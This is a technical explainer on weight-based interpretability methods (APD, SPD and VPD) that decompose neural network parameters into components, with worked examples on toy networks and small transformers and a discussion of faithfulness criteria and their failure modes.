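Requiring an exact sum also does little to determine how the weights are divided among the components. C components, each with N weights, contain CN numbers in total. The sum imposes one equation per weight, so (C − 1)N numbers remain free. For the first matrix of the pentagon network, with ten weights and five components, 40 of the 50 numbers are free. For the toy network with 50 neurons, Braun and colleagues trained 130 components of the MLP's 100,000 weights, and the sum left 12.9 million of the 13 million numbers free.

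If there is only one component (C = 1), it must be the network itself, which satisfies the requirement exactly. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that without some demand for simplicity, one could declare the target model to be one big component and call the decomposition complete.

SPD and VPD exclude that answer by allowing only rank-one pieces, but a great deal of freedom survives. For any two rank-one pieces,

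u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

In the pentagon network, u₁ is (1.22, 0), u₂ is (0.38, 1.16), and v₁ and v₂ read inputs 1 and 2. The left side shows the sensible division, with one piece per input. On the right, one piece reads the sum of the two inputs and writes (0.80, 0.58), while the other reads their difference and writes (0.42, −0.58). If only input 1 is on, the two pieces on the right add up to the correct output, (1.22, 0), but both have to be active. Both divisions sum to the same weights, so the faithfulness loss does not favor either one.

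The same kind of mixing is possible for any number of pieces. VPD splits each MLP's second matrix, which has about 2.4 million weights, into 3,584 rank-one pieces described by 13.8 million numbers in total. Requiring the pieces to sum to the matrix leaves about 11.4 million of these numbers free, even after excluding those that only shift length between a piece's reading direction and its writing direction.

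The sum can also be exact when the components have nothing to do with the network. Braun and colleagues describe a set of components that are separate expert networks, each good at one of the original network's tasks but otherwise unrelated to it. Adding one more component, defined as the original weights minus all the experts, makes the sum exact. Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme version, a lookup table in which every training example has its own component, built only to produce the right output on that example. A single leftover component again makes the sum exact. This leftover has the same form as VPD's remainder, since both are the original weights minus all the other components.

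These constructions are relevant to a claim in the APD paper about feature splitting, the tendency of SAEs and transcoders to divide a pattern into narrower features as they grow. Braun and colleagues consider a layer that applies one linear map. A transcoder could keep adding specialised features, but they argue that APD could not gain by adding components, because the components would then no longer sum to the weights.

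Requiring the components to sum to the weights does not by itself prevent this. Suppose the layer is a rotation R of the plane, and q₁ to q₈ are unit vectors spaced 22.5° apart over a half-circle. Each vector has its own rank-one component, R q_k q_kᵀ. For an input along any q_k, the k-th component alone gives the same output as R, so the input needs only one component, which is simpler than R because it has rank one rather than two. The eight components add up to 4R, and a ninth component equal to −3R corrects the sum. The decomposition therefore satisfies parameter faithfulness exactly, even though it splits a single rotation into eight rank-one components and a correction term.

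APD would reject this particular split for a different reason. It keeps the components with the largest estimated effect on the output. On an input along q₃, the ninth component has three times the effect of the third, so APD would select the ninth and get the wrong answer. In the later work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues instead attribute the absence of feature splitting mainly to the requirement that unused subcomponents can be removed in any combination. The eight pieces fail this requirement when several of them are on without the ninth.

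APD's results also include a mild case of a correct sum with incorrect parts. When Braun and colleagues decomposed a network of the pentagon type, the components added up to W, and each column of W had a component that pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. But those components were on average only 89% as long as the columns. This shrinkage could not be detected from the sum, because the other components made up the missing length. The researchers suspected that each component included small amounts of its neighbours' mechanisms to reproduce the interference between inputs. In a larger version with 40 inputs and ten activations, the components reached 93.5% of the proper length. Bushnaq and colleagues report in the SPD paper that their method avoids this shrinkage.

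### What VPD leaves over

At the end of training, the mean squared error between the sum of VPD's subcomponents and the language model's weights was 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, or a typical error of about 0.0015 per weight. How small this is depends on the size of the weights. The total squared error would be 0.6% of the sum of the squared weights if a typical weight were 0.02, and 0.1% if it were 0.05.

The figure also reflects how heavily the training penalised the remainder. Bushnaq and colleagues multiplied this penalty by ten million and began training with 400 steps that minimised nothing else. Even with such a tiny error, the penalty contributed about 24.0 of the final total loss of 24.6. For other models, they advise raising the multiplier by factors of ten until removing the remainder barely changes the output. Judging the weight error by its effect on the output seems sensible, because the two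 are only loosely connected.

Applying the formula for a linear layer to three extreme cases shows how loosely the weight error constrains the output error here. Several of the model's matrices read from 768 activations that the network has just rescaled to an average square of 1 (ignoring any learned adjustment). Suppose that one of these matrices, with 768 rows and columns, has exactly the average weight error, 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. The mean squared error of its outputs is about 0.002 if the activations are spread evenly over all directions. It is 1.4 if the activations all lie along one direction and the remainder reads only from that direction. It is zero if the remainder reads only from directions in which the activations have no component.

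Unmasked reconstruction directly measures the effect of leaving out the remainder by running the network without it and with every subcomponent fully on. This raised the language model's cross-entropy from 2.71 to 2.72, a loss the original model had reached after 82.4% of its training compute. The remainder therefore barely affects average performance on ordinary text.

The 82.4% is not comparable to the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for their SAE on GPT-4, because an SAE has to reconstruct the activations from a small selection of its features, whereas unmasked reconstruction uses all 38,912 subcomponents at once. Activation methods could easily pass a test like that, since any 768 independent directions, such as the network's own neurons, perfectly reconstruct a list of 768 activations if all of them can be active. Parameter faithfulness is the equivalent of this trivial fact for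 weights. The comparable test for VPD uses only the subcomponents that matter for a given input, about 205 per token on average, and the loss in that test is clearly higher.

Most of the subcomponents in the unmasked run also play almost no part in VPD's account of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues count a subcomponent as alive if its average causal importance is above one in a million, and only 9,972 of the 38,912 are. In the 768-by-768 query matrix of the model's second layer (layer 1, counting from 0), just 15 of the 512 subcomponents are alive. Each subcomponent has rank one, so these 15 add up to a matrix of rank 15 at most. Unless the query matrix is very close to such a matrix, most of it must be in the remainder or in the 497 subcomponents that VPD treats as practically never important.

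VPD's training encourages those other subcomponents to make up the difference. The sparsity penalties apply to causal importance, not size, so a large subcomponent adds no sparsity penalty if its causal importance is always zero. The penalty on the remainder falls whenever any subcomponent fills part of the gap. A small remainder therefore does not show that the subcomponents researchers interpret make up most of the weights. The leftover component in the lookup-table example could also be among the other subcomponents, split into rank-one pieces with zero causal importance.

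This is not necessarily a fault, because networks may well contain weights that do nothing, like the arbitrary numbers in the 900 unused dimensions, and a method that accounts for every weight has to assign them to some component. But it means the small remainder shows only that VPD has assigned nearly all of the weights to some subcomponent. The evidence that the unused subcomponents really are unused has to come from the tests that switch them off.

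Without a remainder, the subcomponents of the eight query and key matrices could not sum exactly to the weights, as parameter faithfulness requires. VPD assigned 512 rank-one subcomponents to each of these matrices, so their sum can have a rank of at most 512. If the original matrix has the full rank of 768, the remainder must have a rank of at least 256. At best, training leaves out only the 256 weakest directions, which may make very little difference.

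### Parameters outside the decomposition

In VPD, "the original weights" are 24 matrices, six in each of the four layers: the query, key, value and output matrices of the attention layer and the two matrices of the MLP. They contain 28.3 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues did not decompose the embedding table, which has 768 numbers for each of the 50,277 tokens, or 38.6 million parameters. The model uses the same table to turn its final activations back into predictions. The decomposition therefore leaves out 58% of the model's parameters, and in any sum over the full network the table would count as one very large component that is always on.

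On the input side, the omission is less serious than the percentage makes it look, because the table is already divided into rows and the network looks up only one for each token it reads. At the output, however, every row contributes to every prediction, and VPD does not identify which parts of the table matter for which predictions.

Neither APD (Braun and colleagues) nor SPD (Bushnaq and colleagues) decomposes biases. Both methods treat all of a network's biases as a single component that is active on every input. Both groups note that this is only a simplification. A bias is equivalent to an extra column in the weight matrix that always receives the input 1, so a method could decompose it like any other weight. In the toy network with 1,000 activations, APD also left out the random matrices at the start and end of the network and decomposed only the MLP between them.

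Five of the pentagon network's 15 parameters are biases. Braun and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, the mechanism for an input should include the bias of the matching output slot. But with all the weights on and only input 1 active, the network depends on three of its biases. Removing the bias of slot 1 would raise that slot's output from 1 to 1.5, and removing the bias of slot 2 or slot 5 would raise that slot's output from the correct value of 0 to 0.46. The biases of slots 3 and 4 make no difference, because those slots are negative even without them. If all five biases are in a single component that is always on, the decomposition doesn't show which of them an input depends on.

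## Reproducing the output with a few selected components

Parameter faithfulness guarantees that the components reproduce the network's output only when all of them are active. Explaining the network's behavior on a single input requires identifying the few components that matter for that input. The obvious way to check the selection is to run the network with only those components, and APD does this as part of training.

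### How APD selects components

For each input, APD estimates how much the output depends on each component, keeps the components with the largest estimates and runs the network again without the others. Measuring the dependence exactly would take a forward pass for every combination of removed components, about 10³⁹ passes for 130 components. Braun and colleagues therefore estimate it from gradients. The gradient ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ is the rate at which output o changes as weight i changes. Multiplying each gradient by the component's entry for that weight, then adding up the products, predicts how far output o would fall if the component disappeared. The component's attribution on an input x combines these predictions over all d outputs:

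A_c(x) = √[ (1/d) Σₒ ( Σᵢ ∂fₒ/∂θᵢ · P_c,ᵢ )² ]

If the network is a single matrix, the formula reduces to ‖P_c x‖/√d. This is exact, because removing P_c from a linear layer changes its output by P_c x.

Nonlinearities make the gradient-based attribution an approximation. In the pentagon network, let each component be one column of W, which also appears as a row of Wᵀ. When only input 1 is on, the estimated effect of removing component 1 is to lower slot 1 by 3, or 1.5 for each of the two matrices. The slot actually falls from 1 to 0, because the component contributes only 1.5 in total and ReLU stops the fall at zero. The estimate is three times too large, but the other four components get attributions of exactly zero, so the ranking, which is all APD uses, is right.

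Gradients can also miss a component altogether. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(2x − 3x), with the weights 2 and −3 belonging to different components. At x = 1 the neuron is off, so both components get an attribution of zero, although removing the −3 alone would raise the neuron's value from 0 to 2. Braun and colleagues expect similar errors in attention layers when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. The method also needs a separate backward pass, which computes the gradients, for every output. This takes little compute for a network with five outputs, but the language model that VPD decomposed has 50,277 outputs for each token.

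APD chooses components by ranking the attributions of a whole batch of examples together and keeping a fixed number of the highest, a procedure called batch top-k. For the pentagon network, it kept 432 components per batch of 2,048 examples, or 0.211 per example. The number is low because each input is on only 5% of the time, so about 77% of the examples are all zeros. Because the limit applies to the whole batch, an example with two inputs on can have two components.

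The selected components add up to a smaller set of weights, κ(x) = Σ_c s_c(x)P_c, where s_c(x) is 1 for a selected component and 0 for the rest. The minimality loss compares the two outputs:

L_minimality(x) = D( f(x | θ), f(x | κ(x)) )

D is the mean squared error or the KL divergence. Training changes the selected components so that they reproduce the output better, which should also raise their attributions on similar inputs.

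### Penalising complicated components

To rule out a single component equal to the whole network, APD also penalises the rank of the selected components, added up over all weight matrices. Rank is a whole number, and gradient-based training can only reduce quantities that change gradually, so APD uses a substitute. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces at right angles to one another. The strengths of these pieces are the matrix's singular values, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. APD's simplicity loss is

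L_simplicity(x) = Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l Σ_m |λ_c,l,m|^p

where λ_c,l,m is the m-th singular value of component c in matrix l. This sum is a power of the Schatten norm. As p approaches 0, every nonzero singular value counts as 1 and the sum approaches the rank. Braun and colleagues set p to 0.9 or 1. At 0.9, two singular values of 0.5 cost 1.07 while a single value of 1 costs 1.00, so the loss favours components with fewer and larger singular values. Computing singular values at every training step would be slow, so APD writes each component as a sum of outer products and uses their sizes instead.

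Unlike rank, this penalty also falls when a component shrinks. Braun and colleagues suspect that the shrinkage in their results comes from a trade-off between this penalty and the output match. A drawback of rank is that the same computation counts as more complicated when a network spreads it over two layers than when it sits in one, so APD slightly favours components that span few layers.

The total loss is L_faithfulness + β·L_minimality + α·L_simplicity. The researchers chose β and α separately for each network, for example β = 1 and α = 0.7 for the pentagon, and β = 10 and α = 20 for its larger version. They report that the choice strongly affected what APD found.

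### The description-length argument

Braun and colleagues derive the last two losses from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of data is the shortest. For each input, the description lists the components the network uses and how strongly it uses each.

Suppose writing down one strength takes α bits. A complete list for C components then takes Cα bits. If only a few strengths are nonzero, listing only the active components and their strengths is shorter. Identifying one of C components takes log₂ C bits, so n active components take n(α + log₂ C) bits. With 100 components, 8 bits per strength and a single active component, this is 14.6 bits instead of 800.

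A component of rank r behaves like r rank-one pieces that share a name. It needs r strengths but only one index, so the full description is

L_MDL(x) = Σ (α · rank(P_c) + log₂ C)

where the sum runs over the active components. The log₂ C terms count active components, which is what the minimality loss tries to keep low, and the α terms add up their ranks, as the simplicity loss does.

The formula also determines when two rank-one pieces should count as one component. Suppose both are active equally often, and when one is active, the other is too with probability q. Merging them saves an index whenever both are active, but adds an unnecessary strength whenever only one is. Merging therefore gives a shorter description on average if q is above 2α/(2α + log₂ C), or 71% with the numbers above. If α is zero, every merge shortens the description, and the result is the original network. As α grows,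 the threshold approaches 100% and the pieces stay separate. There is no correct value of α, so the researcher has to choose how finely to divide the network.

Braun and colleagues add the faithfulness loss, which does not follow from description length, so that the short description describes this network's weights. They argue that components can justifiably be called the network's mechanisms if they sum to its weights, each is simple, and a few are enough to reproduce its output.

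The formula counts the bits needed to name components and state their strengths, but not the bits needed to write down the components themselves. Doubling the number of components adds one bit per active component, and picking one out of a million takes only 20 bits. The formula therefore gives a short description length even to a vast collection of components that each work on a single input. In the later work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues make the more general point that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They know of no principled measure of how simple a component's computation is.

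### Matching hidden activations as well

The selected components can match the network's output without computing it in the same way. For example, suppose a network has two ReLU neurons that each receive x with weight 1, and an output that adds the two. At x = 1, the neurons have the values (1, 1) and the output is 2. The network's weights can be written as the sum of two components, P₁ with the input weights (2, 0) and both output weights, and P₂ with only the input weights (−1, 1). P₁ has an attribution of 4 and P₂ has zero, so APD would select P₁. P₁ alone also gives an output of 2, but the neurons now have the values (2, 0), so one neuron produces the output that originally came from both.

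Comparing the neurons' activations reveals the difference, but scaling P₂ down does not, because the output stays at 2x for positive x whatever fraction of P₂ remains. The difference matters to anyone who wants the components to describe the steps this network takes, even if its behaviour does not depend on which neuron computes the output.

Braun and colleagues worried that matching outputs might be too weak a condition, particularly because their attributions are imperfect. In two of their toy networks, they therefore also trained the selected components to reproduce the original activations after the MLP's nonlinearity, and gave this loss the same weight as parameter faithfulness. They add that this lets APD match a deeper network one layer at a time instead of relearning everything from the output.

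Braun and colleagues did not want to match the activations everywhere. In the pentagon network, when input 1 is on, column 2 of W adds 0.46 to slot 2, which makes no difference after ReLU. A loss on the values before ReLU would still force APD to also select component 2. They call the right balance an open problem.

This qualifies the idea that decomposing weights makes activation reconstruction unnecessary. In those two networks, APD's criteria for a good decomposition included low activation error, the standard by which researchers judge transcoders, even though APD has no learned dictionary of activation directions and no replacement layer with a different functional form. VPD shows that a parameter decomposition can do without this target. None of its five losses compares hidden activations, although the network that predicts causal importance takes them as input.

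Some researchers think that leaving the target out is a mistake. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone do not show which one the model uses on its data. They propose a loss on the squared difference between a matrix's true output and the output of its active components. To test it, they used VPD on one matrix from each of three language models, with and without this extra loss:

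| Model | Intruder score | Overlap between components | Precision of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 → 0.43 | 0.01 → 0.00 | 0.9 → 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.44 → 0.14 | 0.5 → 0.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.18 → 0.24 | 0.9 → 1.1 |

The intruder score is how often a language model finds the odd one out among five texts, four of which activate the same component, so guessing scores 0.2. Overlap is the number of tokens that activate both of two components divided by the number that activate either, and lower is better. Precision compares removing chosen components with removing random ones, and random removal scores 1. Cao and colleagues say that the loss improved interpretability and diversity in all three models, but in their own figures overlap increased on Qwen. The intruder score improved only slightly, and edits to GPT-2 became much less precise. These results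 only weakly support the extra loss. Cao and colleagues were also comparing VPD with their own method, so a more carefully tuned run might give different results.

### What APD found in toy networks

Braun and colleagues tested APD on networks small enough to have a known or expected answer. In the pentagon network, the expected components are the single columns of W. APD's components matched them closely, apart from the shrinkage described in the last section, and the directions were almost as accurate in the version with 40 inputs (an average cosine similarity of 0.996). But these scores for direction and length cannot establish that APD separated the columns, because each comparison uses only one column of a component. A single component equal to W would score 1 on both. The evidence of separation is in the researchers' plots of the five-input network, where each component consists mainly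 of one column.

The five-input case was also fragile. Braun and colleagues got this result only by computing the attributions from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help in other settings. They blame strong interference between the five inputs, which share two dimensions.

A harder test was the toy network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, which is trained to return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for every input. A connection around the MLP carries xᵢ, so the MLP has to compute 100 ReLU functions with half as many neurons. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation, though what such networks really compute is disputed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), covers the dispute. The trained network spreads each function over several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several functions. APD found a component for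 each of the 100 functions, and each component uses largely the same neurons as the original network does for that function.

To check that the components had specialised, the researchers removed half of them at random and ran the network again. In some runs they kept the components responsible for the active inputs, and in others they removed those too. They repeated this 10,000 times with only input 42 active. Removing unrelated components barely changed the output, while removing component 42 destroyed the ReLU function it computes. On the training data, too, the error rose sharply only when the relevant components were missing.

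But the errors clustered around two values in both kinds of run. Some components contained most of one function and a fragment of another. Removing such a component while the second function's input was on caused a high error, even though that function's main component was still there. When the main component was removed instead, the fragment reduced the error. The test therefore suggests that the decomposition separated the functions mostly correctly, with some leakage between them. It sampled only a tiny fraction of the possible removals, because there are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to remove 50 of the 99 unrelated components.

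The leakage depended partly on how many components APD could select. On average one input is on at a time, and Braun and colleagues allowed 1.28 components per example so that a batch would almost never have too few. The surplus led APD to spread some functions over several components, and the error on those functions was large when only one component could be active. With exactly 1 per example, APD split fewer functions, but more components contained two complete functions. When the 50 neurons were divided between two layers, more components combined two functions than in the one-layer network. Forcing every component to have rank one in each layer almost entirely fixed both problems, which gives some support to the use of rank-one subcomponents in SPD and VPD.

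The weakest result came from a network that Braun and colleagues wrote by hand. It adds four wave-like functions of x, each switched on by its own input and computed by its own ten neurons. APD mostly assigned one function to each component, but it also gave some components weights that do not exist in the network and moved other weights into the wrong component. Small changes in the settings caused large changes in the result, and the researchers say they picked the example they show from many runs.

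### A decomposition that memorises its inputs

In these toy networks, an exact or nearly exact sum and accurate sparse outputs went together with sensible components. They need not. Let the network be a single layer whose matrix W is the identity, so that it returns its input unchanged, and let the data contain only (1, 0) and (1, 1), equally often. Writing each matrix as a list of its rows, take three components:

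P₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

P₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]]

P₃ = [[−0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

They add up to the identity exactly. Each of them alone produces these outputs:

| Input | Correct output | P₁ alone | P₂ alone | P₃ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1), not in the data | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) |

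P₁ reproduces the output on (1, 0) and P₂ reproduces it on (1, 1). P₃ isn't needed for any input in the data and serves only to make the components sum to the original weights. The parameter error is zero, and the output error is also zero when one component is used per input. The layer's activations match exactly too, so adding a loss on activations would not reveal anything wrong.

The sensible division of W has one component for each slot of the input. It gives the right output on any input, but (1, 1) needs both components, so the memorising division looks simpler. With 8 bits per strength, the memorising division takes 9.6 bits to describe each input, compared with an average of 13.5 for the sensible division and 16 for the identity as a single component. The simplicity loss gives the same ranking even though P₃ has rank two, because APD only penalises the components it selects.

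APD's attributions do not prevent this, although they ruled out the split rotation in the last section. On (1, 0) the three attributions are 0.71, 0.50 and 0.50, so P₁ ranks first. On (1, 1) they are 0.71, 1.00 and 0.71, so P₂ ranks first. Choosing the top component for each input therefore selects the right one both times. Batch top-k, which ranks the two inputs together, would have a tie for second place, but replacing (1, 0) with (1.1, 0) breaks the tie in favour of P₁ on that input.

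The large attributions of the supposedly unused components are a warning sign, but the ranking ignores them. Braun and colleagues briefly tried another version of APD that penalises the attributions. If the penalty were their sum, the memorising division would score 2.06 per input and the sensible one 1.06. They set this version aside because it worked less well in early experiments, though they did not know why.

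This is a small version of the lookup table that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. P₁ and P₂ are the table's two entries, each important on only one example, and P₃ is the leftover component, which is never important. Building such a table requires only the network's outputs, so its entries give no information about how the network computes those outputs or about new inputs. For example, no single component gives the right answer on the input (0, 1).

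APD could not easily have built such a table in the toy networks. Their inputs took random values from a continuous range, while APD had at most 200 components, so each component had to work for many examples. The good results in those networks are therefore only weak evidence that APD's losses would prevent memorisation elsewhere.

Braun and colleagues recognised the problem and stated a stricter condition, that unused components can be removed wholly or partly, in any combination, without changing the output. The memorising division fails this condition because P₁ and P₂ together turn (1, 0) into (1.5, 0.5). Checking every combination required too much computation, so they used attributions as an estimate.

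## Requiring unused components to be removable in any combination

A stricter condition, mechanistic faithfulness, requires that on any input, every set of components containing the causally important ones reproduces the network's output. The memorising decomposition fails this condition. Braun and colleagues stated it for APD but could only estimate it. SPD and VPD test it by running the network.

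On the input (1, 0), only P₁ is supposed to matter in the memorising decomposition, so the condition covers four sets of components:

| Components switched on | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|
| P₁ | (1, 0) |
| P₁ and P₂ | (1.5, 0.5) |
| P₁ and P₃ | (0.5, −0.5) |
| P₁, P₂ and P₃ | (1, 0) |

APD's minimality loss checks the first row, and parameter faithfulness guarantees the last. Mechanistic faithfulness also checks the two middle rows, where both outputs are wrong. It covers partial removal too, in which a component keeps a fraction of its strength.

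### Components that cancel or replace each other

On the input (1, 0), P₂ contributes (0.5, 0.5) and P₃ contributes (−0.5, −0.5), so removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues use a cancelling pair to show why it is not enough to test removing all the unimportant components at once. Both members of the pair could count as unimportant under that weaker test, but both are important under mechanistic faithfulness.

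P₁ and P₃ cancel in the same way on (1, 1), so all three components are important on both inputs. As a result, the sensible division, with one component per input slot, now has the shorter description. With 8 bits per strength, it still takes 13.5 bits per input, while the memorising division takes 36.8 instead of 9.6.

Some pairs of components can each be removed alone but not together. Suppose that a network outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), and that components A and B supply a = 1 and b = 1. The output is 1 if either component is on and 0 if neither is. Mechanistic faithfulness holds whether we call A important and B unimportant or the reverse, so it doesn't determine which of the two belongs in the explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a related case in the SPD paper, that networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a subcomponent can be causally important even if removing it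 would leave the output unchanged.

### Merging explanations of single inputs

The main argument for such a demanding condition is that it lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the components in S₁ explain the output on x₁, and those in S₂ explain the output on x₂. The union of S₁ and S₂ contains both sets, so by the condition it must give the right output on both inputs. In the memorising decomposition, P₁ explains (1, 0) and P₂ explains (1, 1), but the two together turn (1, 1) into (2, 1). With the sensible division, the union is the whole identity matrix, which gives the right output on both inputs and also on (0, 1), an input that never appears in the data.

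Bushnaq and colleagues hope to build up from explaining single texts to explaining narrow tasks, such as closing brackets, and then the whole model. VPD needs only about 205 subcomponents for an average token, but explaining everything the model does would take nearly ten thousand. Mechanistic faithfulness ensures that explanations are compatible with each other, which is necessary for explaining the whole model but doesn't make the full explanation easy to understand.

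One of their case studies gives an example of an incompatible explanation. After the text "< u , v", the language model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The researchers searched for a small set of subcomponents that still predicted the bracket with the others turned off, and found one with 14. But when they chose the masks of the other subcomponents to do as much damage as possible, the prediction failed completely. They call the 14 subcomponents a very incomplete account of the computation, though useful for locating its core. Someone who merged this explanation with one for another text would have no reason to expect the model to still predict the bracket.

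### How SPD learns what can be removed

Testing every combination is impossible, because there are infinitely many ways to scale the unused components. SPD instead tests random combinations during training, and learns at the same time which subcomponents each input needs. Every subcomponent has its own very small neural network, which takes one number, the dot product of the activations with the subcomponent's reading direction. It outputs the causal importance g, a value from 0 to 1. SPD then scales the subcomponent by the ablation mask

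m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, the mask can take any value between 0 and 1. With g = 0.4 and r = 0.5, it is 0.7. Causal importance therefore sets the lowest value that the mask can take, not the mask itself.

The stochastic loss compares the output of the network with random masks to the original output:

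L_stochastic = average over r of D( f(x | W′(r)), f(x | W) )

W′(r) contains the masked subcomponents, and D is the same error measure as in APD's minimality loss. One random draw per training step is enough in practice. Masking every matrix at once makes this loss noisy, so SPD adds a layerwise loss, which masks one matrix at a time and leaves the others unchanged. Both losses compare final outputs, not the activations of the masked layer.

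A causal importance of 1 for every subcomponent on every input would make these two losses small without identifying anything. SPD therefore penalises importance as well, and the full loss is

L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁·L_stochastic + β₂·L_layerwise + β₃·Σ|g|^p

where the sum runs over all subcomponents. Training lowers g wherever it can do so without spoiling the output.

Random masks are enough to detect the memorising decomposition. On input (1, 0), with P₁ fully on and the other two components scaled by r₂ and r₃, both output slots are wrong by (r₂ − r₃)/2. The mean squared error averages 1/24, or about 0.04, over random draws. On input (1, 1), it averages about 0.08. APD's loss on the same decomposition was zero. To reduce the new loss to zero, training would have to raise the importance of all three components to 1, which the penalty discourages, or find different components.

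### SPD's results in toy networks

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on APD's toy networks and some harder ones. In the pentagon network, each column of W had a subcomponent with a cosine similarity of 1.000. These subcomponents averaged 99.3% of the column's length, compared with 89% for APD. In the version with 40 inputs, the average was 101.0%, compared with 93.5% for APD. SPD has no simplicity loss to reward smaller components. Its penalty can shrink a subcomponent's causal importance to 0.95, for example, but this means only that the network can do without 5% of the subcomponent, whose length stays the same.

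The researchers then inserted an identity matrix between the two matrices of the pentagon network. This tests whether SPD splits a linear map into needlessly specialised pieces, as the rotation example did with its eight components and a correction. SPD found the five columns of W and only two subcomponents of noticeable size for the identity matrix. Two is the smallest number of rank-one pieces that can add up to that matrix. In the version with ten activations, SPD found ten subcomponents for the identity matrix. APD failed on these networks. The result supports the claim that parameter decomposition avoids feature splitting, although these are very small linear maps.

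The toy network with 100 inputs and 50 neurons is harder to interpret. Both APD and SPD split the MLP's first matrix into 100 parts, one per function. For the second matrix, APD found 100 components, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were active together on every input, in effect a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice for the number of active components. They point out that SPD's decomposition reproduces the network's computation more cleanly and agrees better with unpublished theoretical work. But they had been unsure beforehand which answer was correct, so they had to judge between the two results and could not check SPD's decomposition of this matrix against a known answer.

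The decomposition SPD found also depended on the weight of the importance penalty, β₃. When β₃ was too small, one input activated many subcomponents of the first matrix. When it was too large, the second matrix split into roughly one subcomponent per input, much like APD's result, and the output error rose. The original version of SPD allowed masks to fall below zero, and in the later VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that preventing this largely removes the second failure. That failure therefore came mostly from the implementation, not the condition.

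SPD also handled networks that spread the same task over two or three layers, while APD struggled with more than two layers. The result varied with the random starting values, and in the two-layer network the subcomponents made the neurons contribute slightly too much, for reasons the researchers didn't understand. They say SPD is more stable partly because nobody has to choose the number of active components in advance. It also helps that even subcomponents with zero importance usually have nonzero masks, so they still affect the output and training can correct them.

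### SPD in small transformers

The toy networks process each input in isolation, but a word's importance in a text depends on the words around it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025) gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", in which the second "bank" probably matters more for predicting what follows "manager". An importance function that receives one position at a time can't distinguish the two uses of "bank", so the paper adds a small attention layer to the function.

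The first test used a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The model reads a sequence in which a special token appears twice, and has to predict the token that followed its first appearance. The first layer has to record at each position which token came before, and the second has to find the token that came after the special one. SPD found one active subcomponent in each of five of the six query, key and value matrices. It found 11 in the remaining value matrix, which has to carry the identity of the copied token, which can be any of 128. The subcomponents' roles matched the two expected steps.

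With each mask set to its causal importance, the KL divergence from the original output was only 0.0001. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the training included a loss on these same masks. Bushnaq and colleagues warn in the VPD paper that near-perfect reconstruction with importance values as masks becomes trivial once a method trains for it, whether or not the decomposition captures more of the original computation. The intermediate steps matched less well than the output. The KL divergence between the original and reconstructed attention patterns was 0.002 in the second layer but 0.385 in the first. This may be because the training only counted the prediction at the final position, so attention elsewhere could change without penalty.

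A second experiment decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. With so little data, most of the model's weights are unnecessary, and training can use the spare subcomponents to build a new mechanism. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly to the output, while all the others have zero importance. Random masks did not prevent this kind of lookup table from arising during training. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* therefore adds losses that mask randomly selected layers and keep the original weights in the rest, so that a new mechanism has to work alongside the weights it was supposed to replace.

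With these losses, SPD found 96 active subcomponents for the two sentences. Removing the directions of a few of them from the original model's weights made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on the other sentence. Because this test edits the original weights, an artificial mechanism in the decomposed model would be less likely to produce this result. The result is encouraging evidence about the few subcomponents tested, but weak evidence about the other 90 or so.

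### Searching for the worst masks

Random masks measure the average error, but mechanistic faithfulness limits the largest error. If the average were exactly zero, the largest error would be zero too, but training never reaches exactly zero. In the memorising decomposition, the average error over both inputs is 0.06 with random masks and 0.375 with the worst ones. In a larger network, the worst masks can be too rare to find by random sampling. If the output fails only when 20 particular subcomponents are all below half strength, a random mask has about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the failure.

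Random masks also rarely come close to turning off all the unimportant subcomponents at once, which is the case researchers use for an explanation. The mask of a subcomponent with zero importance averages 0.5. With 1,000 such subcomponents, the average mask in a single draw nearly always lies between 0.47 and 0.53, so training mostly uses networks in which about half of the unused weights remain. VPD's results are consistent with this. The language model's cross-entropy is 2.84 with random masks, but 2.94 when every subcomponent with any causal importance is fully on and all the others are off.

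VPD therefore adds an adversarial loss, which uses the most harmful masks that a search can find:

L_adversarial = max over r of (1/B) Σ_b D( f(x_b | W), f(x_b | W′(r)) )

Here B is the number of texts in a batch, and the values r, which Bushnaq and colleagues call sources, are no longer random. The search uses gradient ascent. It calculates how the error would change if each source rose slightly, moves all the sources in the direction that increases the error, and clips them to the range from 0 to 1.

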